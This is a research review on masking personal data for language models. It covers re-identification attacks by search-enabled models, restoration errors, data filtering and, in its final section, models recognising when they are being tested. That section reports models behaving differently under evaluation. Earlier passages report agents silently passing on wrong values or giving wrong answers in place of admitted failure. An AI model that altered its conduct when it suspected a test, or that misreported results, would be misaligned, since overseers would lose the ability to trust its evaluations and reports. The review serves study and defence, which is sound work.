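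That conclusion is about the model's judgement and doesn't show that masking hid the companies. The researchers never asked GPT-3.5 to name them, and some could still be identified from the masked headlines. In a headline reporting that Pfizer would buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars, only "Allergan" was replaced, so anyone who followed business news could have identified the company.

GPT-3.5 nevertheless changed its answer, calling the original headline bad news for Allergan and the masked one good news for the unnamed company. This suggests that it didn't recognise the deal, or at least didn't use what it had learned about it. A newer model that reasons before answering might do both. Researchers could check by asking a model to name each company, then comparing its trading results on the companies it identified with its results on the rest.

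### Interviews with the names removed

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), from Northeastern University, is the closest existing test of the main dispute. Wen and Li needed text about real people whose identities they knew, without exposing anyone's private conversations. They found 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and linked to pages about themselves. GPT-5.4 mini then used facts from those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work.

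Two models checked the interviews for identifying details, and people reviewed every interview that either model flagged. The researchers removed all personal names before the attacks. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. In a separate check, readers could tell these interviews from real ones about half the time, no better than guessing.

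Attackers could run up to ten web searches per interview, and the researchers blocked results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best setups each named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. An attacker could also use the setups' confidence ratings to tell which answers to trust. For the six strongest setups, 18 to 45 per cent of all suggested names were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked as high confidence.

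Identification mostly depended on finding the right page. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the attackers chose it 91 per cent of the time. But three models also identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people without searching, using what they had learned in training. Blocking web access would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

Missed personal names can't explain these results, but the people in the study were unusually easy to find. Everyone had a public page, and the interviews repeated facts from it. When Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in the 1,250 real interviews Anthropic had published, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of participants to check against.

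Both leaks can matter, and their relative size depends on the detector and on the people. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 masked messages, one from each patient, and context alone would identify 3.4 per cent of the patients, or 34 people, as in Anthropic's interviews. A detector that misses the patient's name in one message out of ten exposes about 100 people, so improving it should come first. If it misses only one in a hundred, it exposes about 10, and most of the remaining risk comes from context. Patients' messages differ from long interviews about work, so the 34 is only an illustration.

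### Rewriting as a defence

Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 of the interviews that at least one attacker had solved. The table gives the average success of twelve attacker setups and the success of the best one.

| Treatment, after the names had already gone | Characters changed | Average attacker | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks any remaining names and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
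| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A trained model picks passages to redact | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False values replace known facts about the person | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Presidio had little left to mask. The identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a length of time. To find such phrases, Wen and Li had a model analyze the attackers' searches and mark the passages that had helped the attackers. They then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to mark similar passages in new interviews. The trained model worked much better than Presidio but removed six times as much text.

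False values worked about as well while changing less. But some attackers noticed that a false detail didn't fit, treated it as a transcription error and kept the name that the other details suggested. A false value can therefore fail when enough true context surrounds it. This method also needs a list of true facts about each person, and a clinic would have only part of that list.

Telling the attacking model to protect privacy lowered the average success to 21.6 per cent, and two setups named nobody. A real attacker would leave that instruction out. It is more relevant to a clinic's own agent, but a name left out of the agent's answer can still appear in its searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two setups that named nobody, yet the person's name came up in its searches for 62 per cent of the interviews. In one run, a model typed the person's real name into two searches and then returned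 an empty answer, so the search company would still have received the name.

Wen and Li didn't measure how useful the protected interviews remained. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, measured both usefulness and protection on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an earlier attack had solved. Their own method, AURA, separates the choice of what to hide from the choice of what to put there:

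1. A model with web search looks for details that could identify the speaker.
2. A model rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. Software compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed.
3. A model writes several new versions of those passages only. Other models score each version for what it gives away and what it loses, and AURA picks the safest.

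A judge model measured usefulness by checking how much a researcher could still learn about the speakers and what they said. The attacker in the table is GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest of the three attackers Li and colleagues used.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
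| Repeated rewriting, an earlier method by Staab and colleagues | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random replacement, budget of 140 per word | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random replacement, budget of 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA did better than the earlier rewriting method on both measures. Random replacement protected everyone only when it left nothing useful, and with a larger budget it did worse than AURA on both measures. Some of the 53 speakers might have escaped a second attack even without protection, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual counts.

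Much of AURA's advantage comes from the web search in its first step. A version with the same Qwen model that looked only for eight standard traits, such as age and occupation, left 12 speakers identifiable. That search is awkward for a clinic because a model has to read the unmasked message and look up its most revealing details, which sends them to a search company before the masking begins. AURA also preserves what a researcher needs from an interview, which is different from what an agent needs. If it turned "Thursday after three" into "later in the week", Helen's email would be safer, but the agent couldn't book her appointment.

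### A test that would settle it

Researchers could settle the question by giving the same attacker, with reasoning and web search, three versions of the same documents. The first would have every name and other direct identifier masked by hand, with the context left as written. The second would restore a known share of the names, as if a detector had missed them. The third would hide all the names and the revealing context. If the attacker identified almost nobody in the first version but many people in the second, Maier and colleagues would be right about where to spend money. If it identified nearly as many people in the first as in the second, better detection would do little good.

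The experiment would need people whose identities the researchers know, including some who have little information about them online. It should also run each attacker without search, to show how much of its success comes from memory. Charpentier and Lison had the hand-marked documents but a weak attacker. Wen and Li had strong attackers and known identities, but they didn't vary the number of missed names, and everyone in their study had a public page. Wen and Li plan to let other researchers test attacks and defences on their interviews through a controlled service.

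The hard part would be deciding what counts as perfect detection. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people decided what to hide in realistic documents. They agreed with the researchers on 89 per cent of the items that should always be hidden and 94 per cent of the text that was safe to leave, but on only 48 per cent of the items whose sensitivity depends on context. Helen's lighthouse is this kind of item. If the clinic counts it as an identifier, a detector that leaves it in has missed something, and Maier's claim that leaks come from missed identifiers becomes true by definition. The experimenters would therefore have to fix the list of what to hide before any attack began.

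## Errors that appear only after the hidden values are restored

Even if a detector hides every name and nobody can identify Helen Marsh from the rest of her email, the clinic still has to restore the hidden values in the model's answer. The restorer's table doesn't record what the sentence around a name should mean, so an answer can be wrong even when every value in it is real. The errors a reader would notice are mostly the less harmful ones.

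| What goes wrong | Example at the clinic | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model alters a placeholder | It writes [PATIENT_3] for [PERSON_3], and the restorer finds no match | Yes, because the label stays in the letter |
| The model drops a placeholder | It writes "a relative" instead of [PERSON_2], so the reply doesn't say that the clinic texted Ruth | Often not |
| The model invents a placeholder | It thanks [PERSON_4], who has no entry in the table | Yes |
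| The software restores a name in the wrong grammatical form | A letter in Russian calls Mr Kharitonov "Kharitony" | Yes, if the reader knows Russian |
| A value goes to the wrong person | Ruth gets the appointment for Helen's knee | Only by checking against the email |
| The model reasons from a false value | A surrogate birth date makes Helen 51, so the agent books the doctor, although patients over sixty should see the nurse first | Rarely, because the reply looks normal |
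| The detector masks an ordinary word | It takes the month of June for a woman's name, and the reply offers to send June a copy | Sometimes |

### Restoring names in 1,520 answers

In October 2026 Beskorovainyi published a benchmark that measures how well values survive being hidden and then restored. A program generated 1,000 fictional documents in Russian and 1,000 in UK English, including contracts, business letters and hospital discharge summaries. About two in five contained typos, odd spacing or numbers in unusual formats, such as digits written as words. Beskorovainyi also built one of the tested tools, pii-roundtrip, by adding rules to two existing detectors. The documents and pass marks were public before the final test began.

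Two small models, Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (12 billion), then each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 of the masked documents in each language. This made 380 answers per model and language.

| Documents and model | Name placeholders restored correctly | Placeholders the model invented |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Qwen 3.5 | 100% | 21 |
| UK, Gemma 4 | 99.97% | 0 |
| Russian, Qwen 3.5 | 94.58% | 85 |
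| Russian, Gemma 4 | 94.74% | 0 |

In 760 English answers, the scoring program counted one failed placeholder, wrongly. Beskorovainyi checked it by hand and found that the name was right, but the program had compared it with someone else's. The models had altered 65 placeholders, and pii-roundtrip restored them all because it accepts small changes, such as a missing bracket or an extra word before the label.

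Russian is harder because names change their endings with grammatical case. The software has to work out a name's basic form, store it, and then produce whichever form the new sentence needs. It got about one name in twenty wrong. Since answers averaged seven names each, about a quarter of the Russian answers had at least one wrong name.

Beskorovainyi checked all 289 failures by hand, including the false alarm in English. In 188 cases the tool had stored the right name, but a component borrowed from another tool gave it the wrong ending, as with "Kharitony", a plural. In 82 cases the stored name was already wrong, such as "Timofya" for Timofey. Another 11 came from a shortcut for first names missing from the dictionary, in which the software finds the right ending by using a more common name of the same type. In these cases it never swapped the original name back in, so the letter contained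 a different first name, which a reader could easily accept as correct. The other eight were scoring mistakes.

### How the scoring program missed them

Earlier versions of the scoring program would have scored restoration in Russian at 99.8 to 99.9 per cent for placeholders of all kinds. The final version scores it at about 98.9 per cent, and lower for names alone. The earlier versions accepted the plural as a valid form of a surname. They also compared each answer with the value the tool had stored, not with the original document, so a name the tool had stored wrongly counted as correct if the answer matched the stored value. One of these versions found no failures in 1,520 answers on the previous set of test documents. When Beskorovainyi rescored those answers with the final version, only 93.8 to 95.0 per cent of the Russian names were right.

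Restoration rates can also be misleadingly high because they exclude the worst failures, the answers in which the model used no labels. A Russian tool called pii-guard uses longer labels, similar to the tags in a web page, and gives the model its own instructions for handling them. With those instructions, Qwen used no labels in 25 of 40 answers, and instead described the people in words or left them out. The tool's restoration rate was still 99.8 per cent, because it covered only the 15 answers that contained labels.

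Restoration errors also depend on how strictly the restorer searches for labels. In another run, Gemma left the closing slash off 29 of pii-guard's labels in a single answer. The tool's strict search restored none of them, while a more tolerant search restored them all.

Invented placeholders also don't count as failures in these rates, though they stay visible after the hidden values are restored. In most of the examples Beskorovainyi saved, the model was replying to a Russian certificate and used [ORG_2] for an organisation that the document never named.

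### Missed values, and the limits of the benchmark

The benchmark also counted documents in which a tool left a whole sensitive value visible. The best existing tools did this in 61 per cent of the Russian documents and 58 per cent of the UK ones, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 per cent for pii-roundtrip. The rates are high partly because the documents were long, with an average of between 26 and 30 sensitive values each.

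The test was also hard for the existing tools. The two best tools leaked in 41 and 38 per cent of the documents without typos or unusual formats. The best Russian tool, pii-guard, has no category for organisations, and its leak rate across all the documents falls to 32 per cent if organisations are excluded.

Beskorovainyi had improved pii-roundtrip over six earlier rounds of documents from the same generator, while the other tools ran with their standard settings. The gap would probably be smaller on real documents, but nobody has tested this. The poor result for Russian names is easier to trust, because Beskorovainyi published it even though it reflects badly on the tool. It is less clear how the results would carry over to larger models, which may copy labels more reliably but may also rephrase more freely.

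The most serious gap is that the scoring program never checked whether a value had returned to the right place. It counted a name as restored if the name appeared anywhere in the answer, so a letter that swapped the two names and asked the landlord to pay the tenant's rent would have scored full marks.

### The right name in the wrong place

An early version of pii-roundtrip could have produced such a letter. It gave people who shared a surname the same placeholder, so a landlord and a tenant from one family became a single party, as Helen and Ruth Marsh would have. Beskorovainyi calls this failure "worse than a leak" because a user is unlikely to notice it.

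Later versions also compare first names, initials and gender, and give an unclear mention its own placeholder. This makes the opposite error more likely, where one person appears to be two. In a lease this is usually the safer mistake, because each placeholder is still restored to the right name.

Surrogates can also give different people the same name. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, used a very small model to generate false names. In a pilot, it replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", which it had copied from an example in its instructions. If two of these people appeared in one document, the restorer couldn't match each "Alice Johnson" to the correct original name.

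The pilot's automatic check looked only for blank answers and for false names identical to the real ones. It found no copies of the real names in 509 calls to the model. Sadani and Kumar fixed the fault by choosing new examples for each name, in the same language where possible. The model still copies from a small pool of names, so some collisions seem likely. The study did not include restoring the real values, so it can't show how many would have been restored incorrectly.

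A false name may also match something else in the answer. Suppose Sarah Mitchell has become Ashley Wise, and the answer also mentions Ashley County. Replacing "Ashley" wherever it appears would turn the place into Sarah County. Jathanna describes a restorer that avoids this error by searching for the complete false name first. If it can't find that, it searches for the separate parts of the name, and then for similar spellings.

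Under this rule, if a letter opens with "Dear Jonathon Reed" and later says "Mr Reed", the software restores the greeting but may leave the false surname below it. Even with the rule, the software may change "Ashley County" if the model writes only "Dear Ashley", because the software doesn't find the full name and searches for "Ashley" instead.

Jathanna reports that no surrogates remained in the restored answers to 1,124 test queries. This measure, like Beskorovainyi's, would not detect a real name in the wrong place. Nobody appears to have measured how often a restorer assigns a value to the wrong person, although this may be the most harmful error.

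### Conclusions drawn from a false value

Restoring the hidden values changes the names in an answer but not the reasoning behind it. For questions such as which pharmacies are open nearby, Jathanna's tool keeps the street and changes the house number by between two and eight, because a false town would make the answer useless. But if the message mentions a sensitive subject, such as abortion, domestic violence or a shelter, the tool replaces the location completely.

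Someone looking for a shelter could therefore get a list for another town with their own address restored at the top, and might not find out until they rang one of the numbers. This is an inference from the design, not an observed case, because Jathanna compared the wording of masked and original questions but didn't grade the answers.

Better surrogates avoid some contradictions. Yermilov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell altered texts from originals, and found that it did much worse when a language model had chosen the replacements to suit the context. The text was more coherent, which should help a model reason about it. But a false value that fits well is also harder for the model to detect. If a surrogate makes Helen 51 and nothing else in her email suggests her age, the agent will apply the rule for younger patients without checking. The placeholder [DATE_OF_BIRTH_1] would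 at least have shown that the date was missing.

No study has counted these errors separately. Deußer and colleagues scored answers after restoration, so these errors would have lowered the score, but a lost placeholder or a missing fact would have lowered it too.

### Two ordinary words, masked for eleven days

Over-masking is easier to find by accident than by testing, as the team that built a support assistant for a Romanian government agency discovered. *RAGAL*, the team's report, describes masking software that collected technicians' usernames from system logs and then hid those names throughout 15,073 old support tickets. The software also added two common Romanian words to its list because they labeled fields in the logs and looked like usernames.

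It then masked both words everywhere for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 of the roughly 25,000 passages that the assistant searches. Nobody noticed until one of the damaged passages appeared in a search. The builders now reject any supposed username that appears in more than 1,000 tickets, since a word that common is almost certainly not a person's username.

Masking still helped the assistant overall. After the main round, it passed 23 of 27 automatic checks, and the newly passed ones concerned drafts of database corrections. But a better average doesn't rule out damage to particular passages, especially when the test has so few questions.

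RAGAL masks its records permanently, so anyone who read the right passage could see the damage. Restoring the two masked words in each answer could have hidden it, because the reader would have seen normal text from a model that had worked without them. Masking also caused false alarms at Attic Security, where Claude couldn't tell what service it was calling because `Mail.ReadWrite` was masked.

### When nobody reads the result first

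A person who receives a draft letter can delete a stray [ORG_2] placeholder before sending it, but an agent often acts before anyone can correct such an error. In Anthropic's spreadsheet example, neither the model nor a person sees the customers' real details before the sales database stores them.

Suppose a letting agency's AI agent has to return a deposit to a tenant. The model writes a payment to [PERSON_1], and the client software looks up the account. If the landlord and the tenant share that placeholder, the money may go to the landlord. The bank has no reason to reject the payment, because the account exists and the name matches.

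Errors that a reader would forgive can do more harm in a tool call. A Russian reader will understand whom "Kharitony" refers to, but an exact-name search in a database will find no record. The agent might then create a second record for the same man. A phone number field will probably reject an invented label such as [PHONE_7], but a notes field will store it.

The agent may then build on the mistake. If the restorer puts Ruth's name into a request for Helen's records, the records system returns Ruth's details. The software masks them, so the model receives a normal-looking answer to its question about Helen. Attic's invented user misdirected an investigation in much the same way.

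There is good evidence that agents handle such results badly. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,665 tools and 327 retail tasks that each took at least five tool calls. In some runs, the researchers replaced necessary tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one way to finish the task. Some faulty tools returned an error message, while others returned a wrong value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund.

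| What the faulty tool returned | How often agents used it as a value in a later call |
|---|---|
| An error message | 0% |
| A wrong value with no warning, average of four models | 42.2% |
| The same, GPT-5.4 | 55.9% |
| The same, Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% |

With only one working route left, all four models completed fewer tasks when tools failed silently than when tools returned error messages or did a different job. In the runs without any replaced tools, GPT-5.4 usually ended a failed task by saying that it couldn't find the answer, while Llama gave a wrong value in 82 per cent of its failures. In a payment system, an operator would much prefer an admitted failure to a wrong value.

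A restoration error would often be harder to spot than "tuna", because it puts a real value of the right type in the expected place. But these percentages don't show how often a clinic's agent would go wrong, because the researchers deliberately broke tools the task needed, and newer models may be less likely to accept odd results. No study has put restoration errors into an agent's tool calls and followed what happened next.

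### Checks, and what gets past them

The PlanBench-XL results suggest turning silent errors into explicit ones wherever possible. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict restorer that does part of this. It replaces a placeholder only if the placeholder has an entry in the table and passes further checks against details stored with that entry. It leaves altered and invented placeholders alone, however closely they resemble real ones. An agent's software could go further by blocking any tool call that still contains such a placeholder and sending the model an error message.

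Strict rules reject some harmless mistakes. A tolerant restorer correctly handled all 65 altered placeholders in Beskorovainyi's English answers, but strict rules might have left every one unrestored. A reasonable compromise would be to accept small changes to placeholders in a draft letter, which a person will read, and require an exact match in a payment.

Neither kind of restorer can tell that the model has confused two valid labels. [PERSON_2] and [PERSON_3] both have entries, and both stand for people, so either will pass. Other checks catch different errors:

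| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the restored text for leftover labels and false names | Altered and invented placeholders | Dropped placeholders; real names in the wrong place |
| Compare the labels in the request with those in the answer | Dropped placeholders | Swapped people; it also flags summaries that rightly leave someone out |
| Make sure that no two people have the same false name | Collisions such as "Alice Johnson" | Two people whom the software has already treated as one |
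| Look for masked words that are unusually common | Errors like the one in RAGAL | Rare words masked by mistake |
| Compare a call with the organisation's own records | A name and birth date that don't belong together | A complete set of details for the wrong person |

After the eleven-day mistake, in which the masking removed an ordinary word, RAGAL's builders also added a test that fails if an answer contains any full name from their list of people. The test catches names that the masking missed, but it can't detect ordinary words that the masking removed.

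*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes a check that runs before the text leaves the user's machine. A local model tries to answer questions about the task from the masked text alone. If it can't, the masking has probably removed too much. The check could reveal that the clinic's detector had hidden "Thursday". In one test, where only some of the tasks depended heavily on sensitive details, the software released 67.5 per cent of the texts automatically and sent the rest to a person.

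A check run before the prompt is sent can't catch mistakes in the answer, because the model hasn't written it yet. Hu and colleagues point out that restoring hidden values from a table also fails when the answer expresses the hidden content in different words. If the model writes "your home town" instead of [CITY_1], the restorer finds no placeholder to replace.

Comparing a call with existing records seems the most promising defence against mixing people up. A booking for Ruth Marsh, born 4 June 1961, would fail this check because the birth date belongs to Helen. The check needs at least two values that independently identify the same person, and the clinic may hold no record for Ruth. None of these studies tested this defence.

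The remaining option is to show a person the restored call before it runs, preferably beside the original message. That person might then notice that the appointment is for the wrong sister. RAGAL works similarly: the assistant only drafts database corrections, and a technician reviews and runs them. Review won't catch every error, because people approve requests that look normal. Reviewing every call would also take much of the time an agent saves, so an operator might reserve review for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

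## Whether withheld facts stay hidden as models improve

If a developer withholds a fact from a model as a safeguard, the safeguard fails once the model can work out the fact or get it elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether this will happen as models improve. Experiments on language models now give a partial answer, which depends heavily on the kind of fact.

### Knowledge removed before training

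In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They drew up a list of specialist terms and searched the training text for them. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it.

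The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice exam on related but less dangerous topics. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores in other subjects didn't noticeably fall.

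Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the older safeguards.

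Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the knowledge. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such text, though the researchers point out that a person could then run the same search without the model. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the subject, blocked answers based on the abstracts. All the defences failed when the researchers combined further training with text in the prompt.

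The researchers also tried something close to a surrogate by adding false biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' exam scores. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual words as well as whole documents. In the strictest version, they redacted the training data by replacing every medical word with the same mark.

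The researchers measured the effect by how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. For their largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used. When they deleted whole documents instead, it was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion).

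| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but they still did better than smaller filtered models on the subject removed from their training data. "Filtering works better with scale" therefore refers only to the widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models, and a developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of ability can't rely on that gap alone.

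The protection was also cheap to remove. Training the largest protein model on the missing sequences restored its performance and cost at most about $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone with the skills and a suitable dataset.

The two 2026 studies disagree about how the retraining needed to restore performance grows with model size. As a share of the original training, it rose in the protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. *DETER* (2026) tries to increase the retraining needed by also training the model against the unwanted subject. In a small, 113-million-parameter model, this made the subject harder to relearn, and it harmed general ability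 less when the developers had also filtered the data.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses, or from a handful of examples it finds with a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

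Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, from almost anywhere.

### Facts that no document states

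A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave evidence for it in thousands of other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such evidence during training. In one task, they gave five famous cities code names and trained GPT-3.5 on distances between these cities and others, such as the 16,900 km between City 50337 and Sydney.

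That distance alone only places City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points at most, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't get the answer from a close neighbour, and they added small errors to the distances.

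After about 5,000 examples per city, the model was asked what City 50337 (Paris) was. The prompt contained no distances, and the model could not reason in writing before answering. On average, it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred, for instance to choose the food people commonly eat in that city.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. But performance was unreliable, especially with more complicated hidden rules, and they thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety. The Paris task was also relatively easy, because the model saw thousands of consistent examples about a single question and already knew the city well. Working out which familiar city a code name stands for is easier than discovering a laboratory method that the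 model has never read about.

Later experiments have found models inferring facts about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that developers trained to choose risky options. When asked, the models could describe themselves as risky, although the training had never applied that word to them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it lived in that century. These results show that a model can draw a broad conclusion from narrow training, but not that it can rebuild a body of technical knowledge.

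*Deep Ignorance* is better evidence on that point. Its filtered models were trained on plenty of ordinary science, yet they scored at chance on the harder version of the exam. If the remaining documents implied the missing facts, the models did not infer them. But the models were small and answered without reasoning at length, so the result can't be extended to the strongest models of 2026.

The clues in an agent's prompt are usually scattered. Current models use them better than 2024 models did, but they still miss many. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could infer a hidden structure from examples and then use it in a new task. Many leading reasoning models did much better than open ones, but none fully solved the task. *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses messy everyday material such as group conversations and activity records,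 found that models often follow the most obvious cues and miss relationships that the material only implies.

### Whether a task is a test

Developers have a strong reason to keep a model from knowing that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result is a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It is a good case for studying whether withheld facts stay hidden, because the model can infer that it is being tested only from the task and from what it learned in training about how tests usually look.

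According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

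Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve models and 746 transcripts, including some from tests that developers now use before releasing a model. They chose the question's wording separately for each model, because wording that works well for one can fail with another.

| Company | Lowest score | Newest model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
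| Google | 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.87 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 (GPT-5.4) |

In each company's range, the newest model scored highest. The Anthropic comparison is also between a small model and a large one, so release date explains only part of that difference. The scores can't be compared directly with those of Needham and colleagues, who used different transcripts. The choice of transcripts matters considerably, because every model tended to rate conversations that Claude had written as more like real use.

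The effect of size alone is less clear. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in models' internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use. Across 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the pattern became clearer with size, along a smooth curve. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the curve. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family. The score for Qwen 2.5 rose, fell and partly recovered as the models grew. For Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

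Manek also found that models can hold information they don't use when asked. The smallest Llama model had the clearest internal pattern, with a score of 0.87, but was right only 51 per cent of the time when asked to classify the texts. A developer who judges a model by its written answers may therefore underestimate how much information it holds.

Companies publish similar figures in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In October 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Later that month, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said it didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model had often recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

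The figures below for Claude models come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by Li and colleagues, by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*, and in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, as reported by Forkast.

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written remarks about being tested, earlier and later in training | 20%, then 80% |
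| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts with internal signs of suspicion | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Transcripts with written remarks, in one alignment test | about 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Samples showing awareness, at high reasoning effort | 41.1% |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the testers used different tasks and counted different things. The Mythos figures show how much the result depends on the method. The model mentioned a test in only 1.1 per cent of its turns, but in 6.5 per cent its internal activity suggested that it recognised one without saying so.

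The trend is clearer when a developer compares its own models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model writes remarks about testing significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The card reports only modest effects on behaviour so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons not to treat an absence of observed failures as proof of reliability.

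Better test design can remove some clues, such as an unrealistic file system or an obviously invented company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that other clues may be unavoidable because many of the dangers they test for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to a model. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

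### Why some facts stay hidden

The facts that have stayed hidden are those for which the model's other information provides little evidence. The table compares them, beginning with the clinic's random password.

| Withheld fact | What still points to it | What a stronger model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A random password | Nothing | Nothing |
| Specialist knowledge removed from training | Related subjects, missed documents, search results | Possibly the ability to learn from fewer leftovers |
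| A familiar thing behind a code name | Many consistent examples | Better success, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| That a task is a test | The task itself | Better recognition in each company's newest models |

Whether withheld facts stay hidden also depends on how much a model has to infer. Whether a task is a test is a yes-or-no question, which a single odd detail may answer. To reconstruct specialist knowledge, a model would have to infer many separate facts, some of which came from experiments whose results nobody could have predicted from a textbook.

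The clues also come from different sources. A developer can delete a document permanently, but a tester has to build a new situation for each test, and the test's purpose shapes that situation. A model can therefore infer the purpose even after the tester has removed the obvious clues, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some planning problems from their structure alone.

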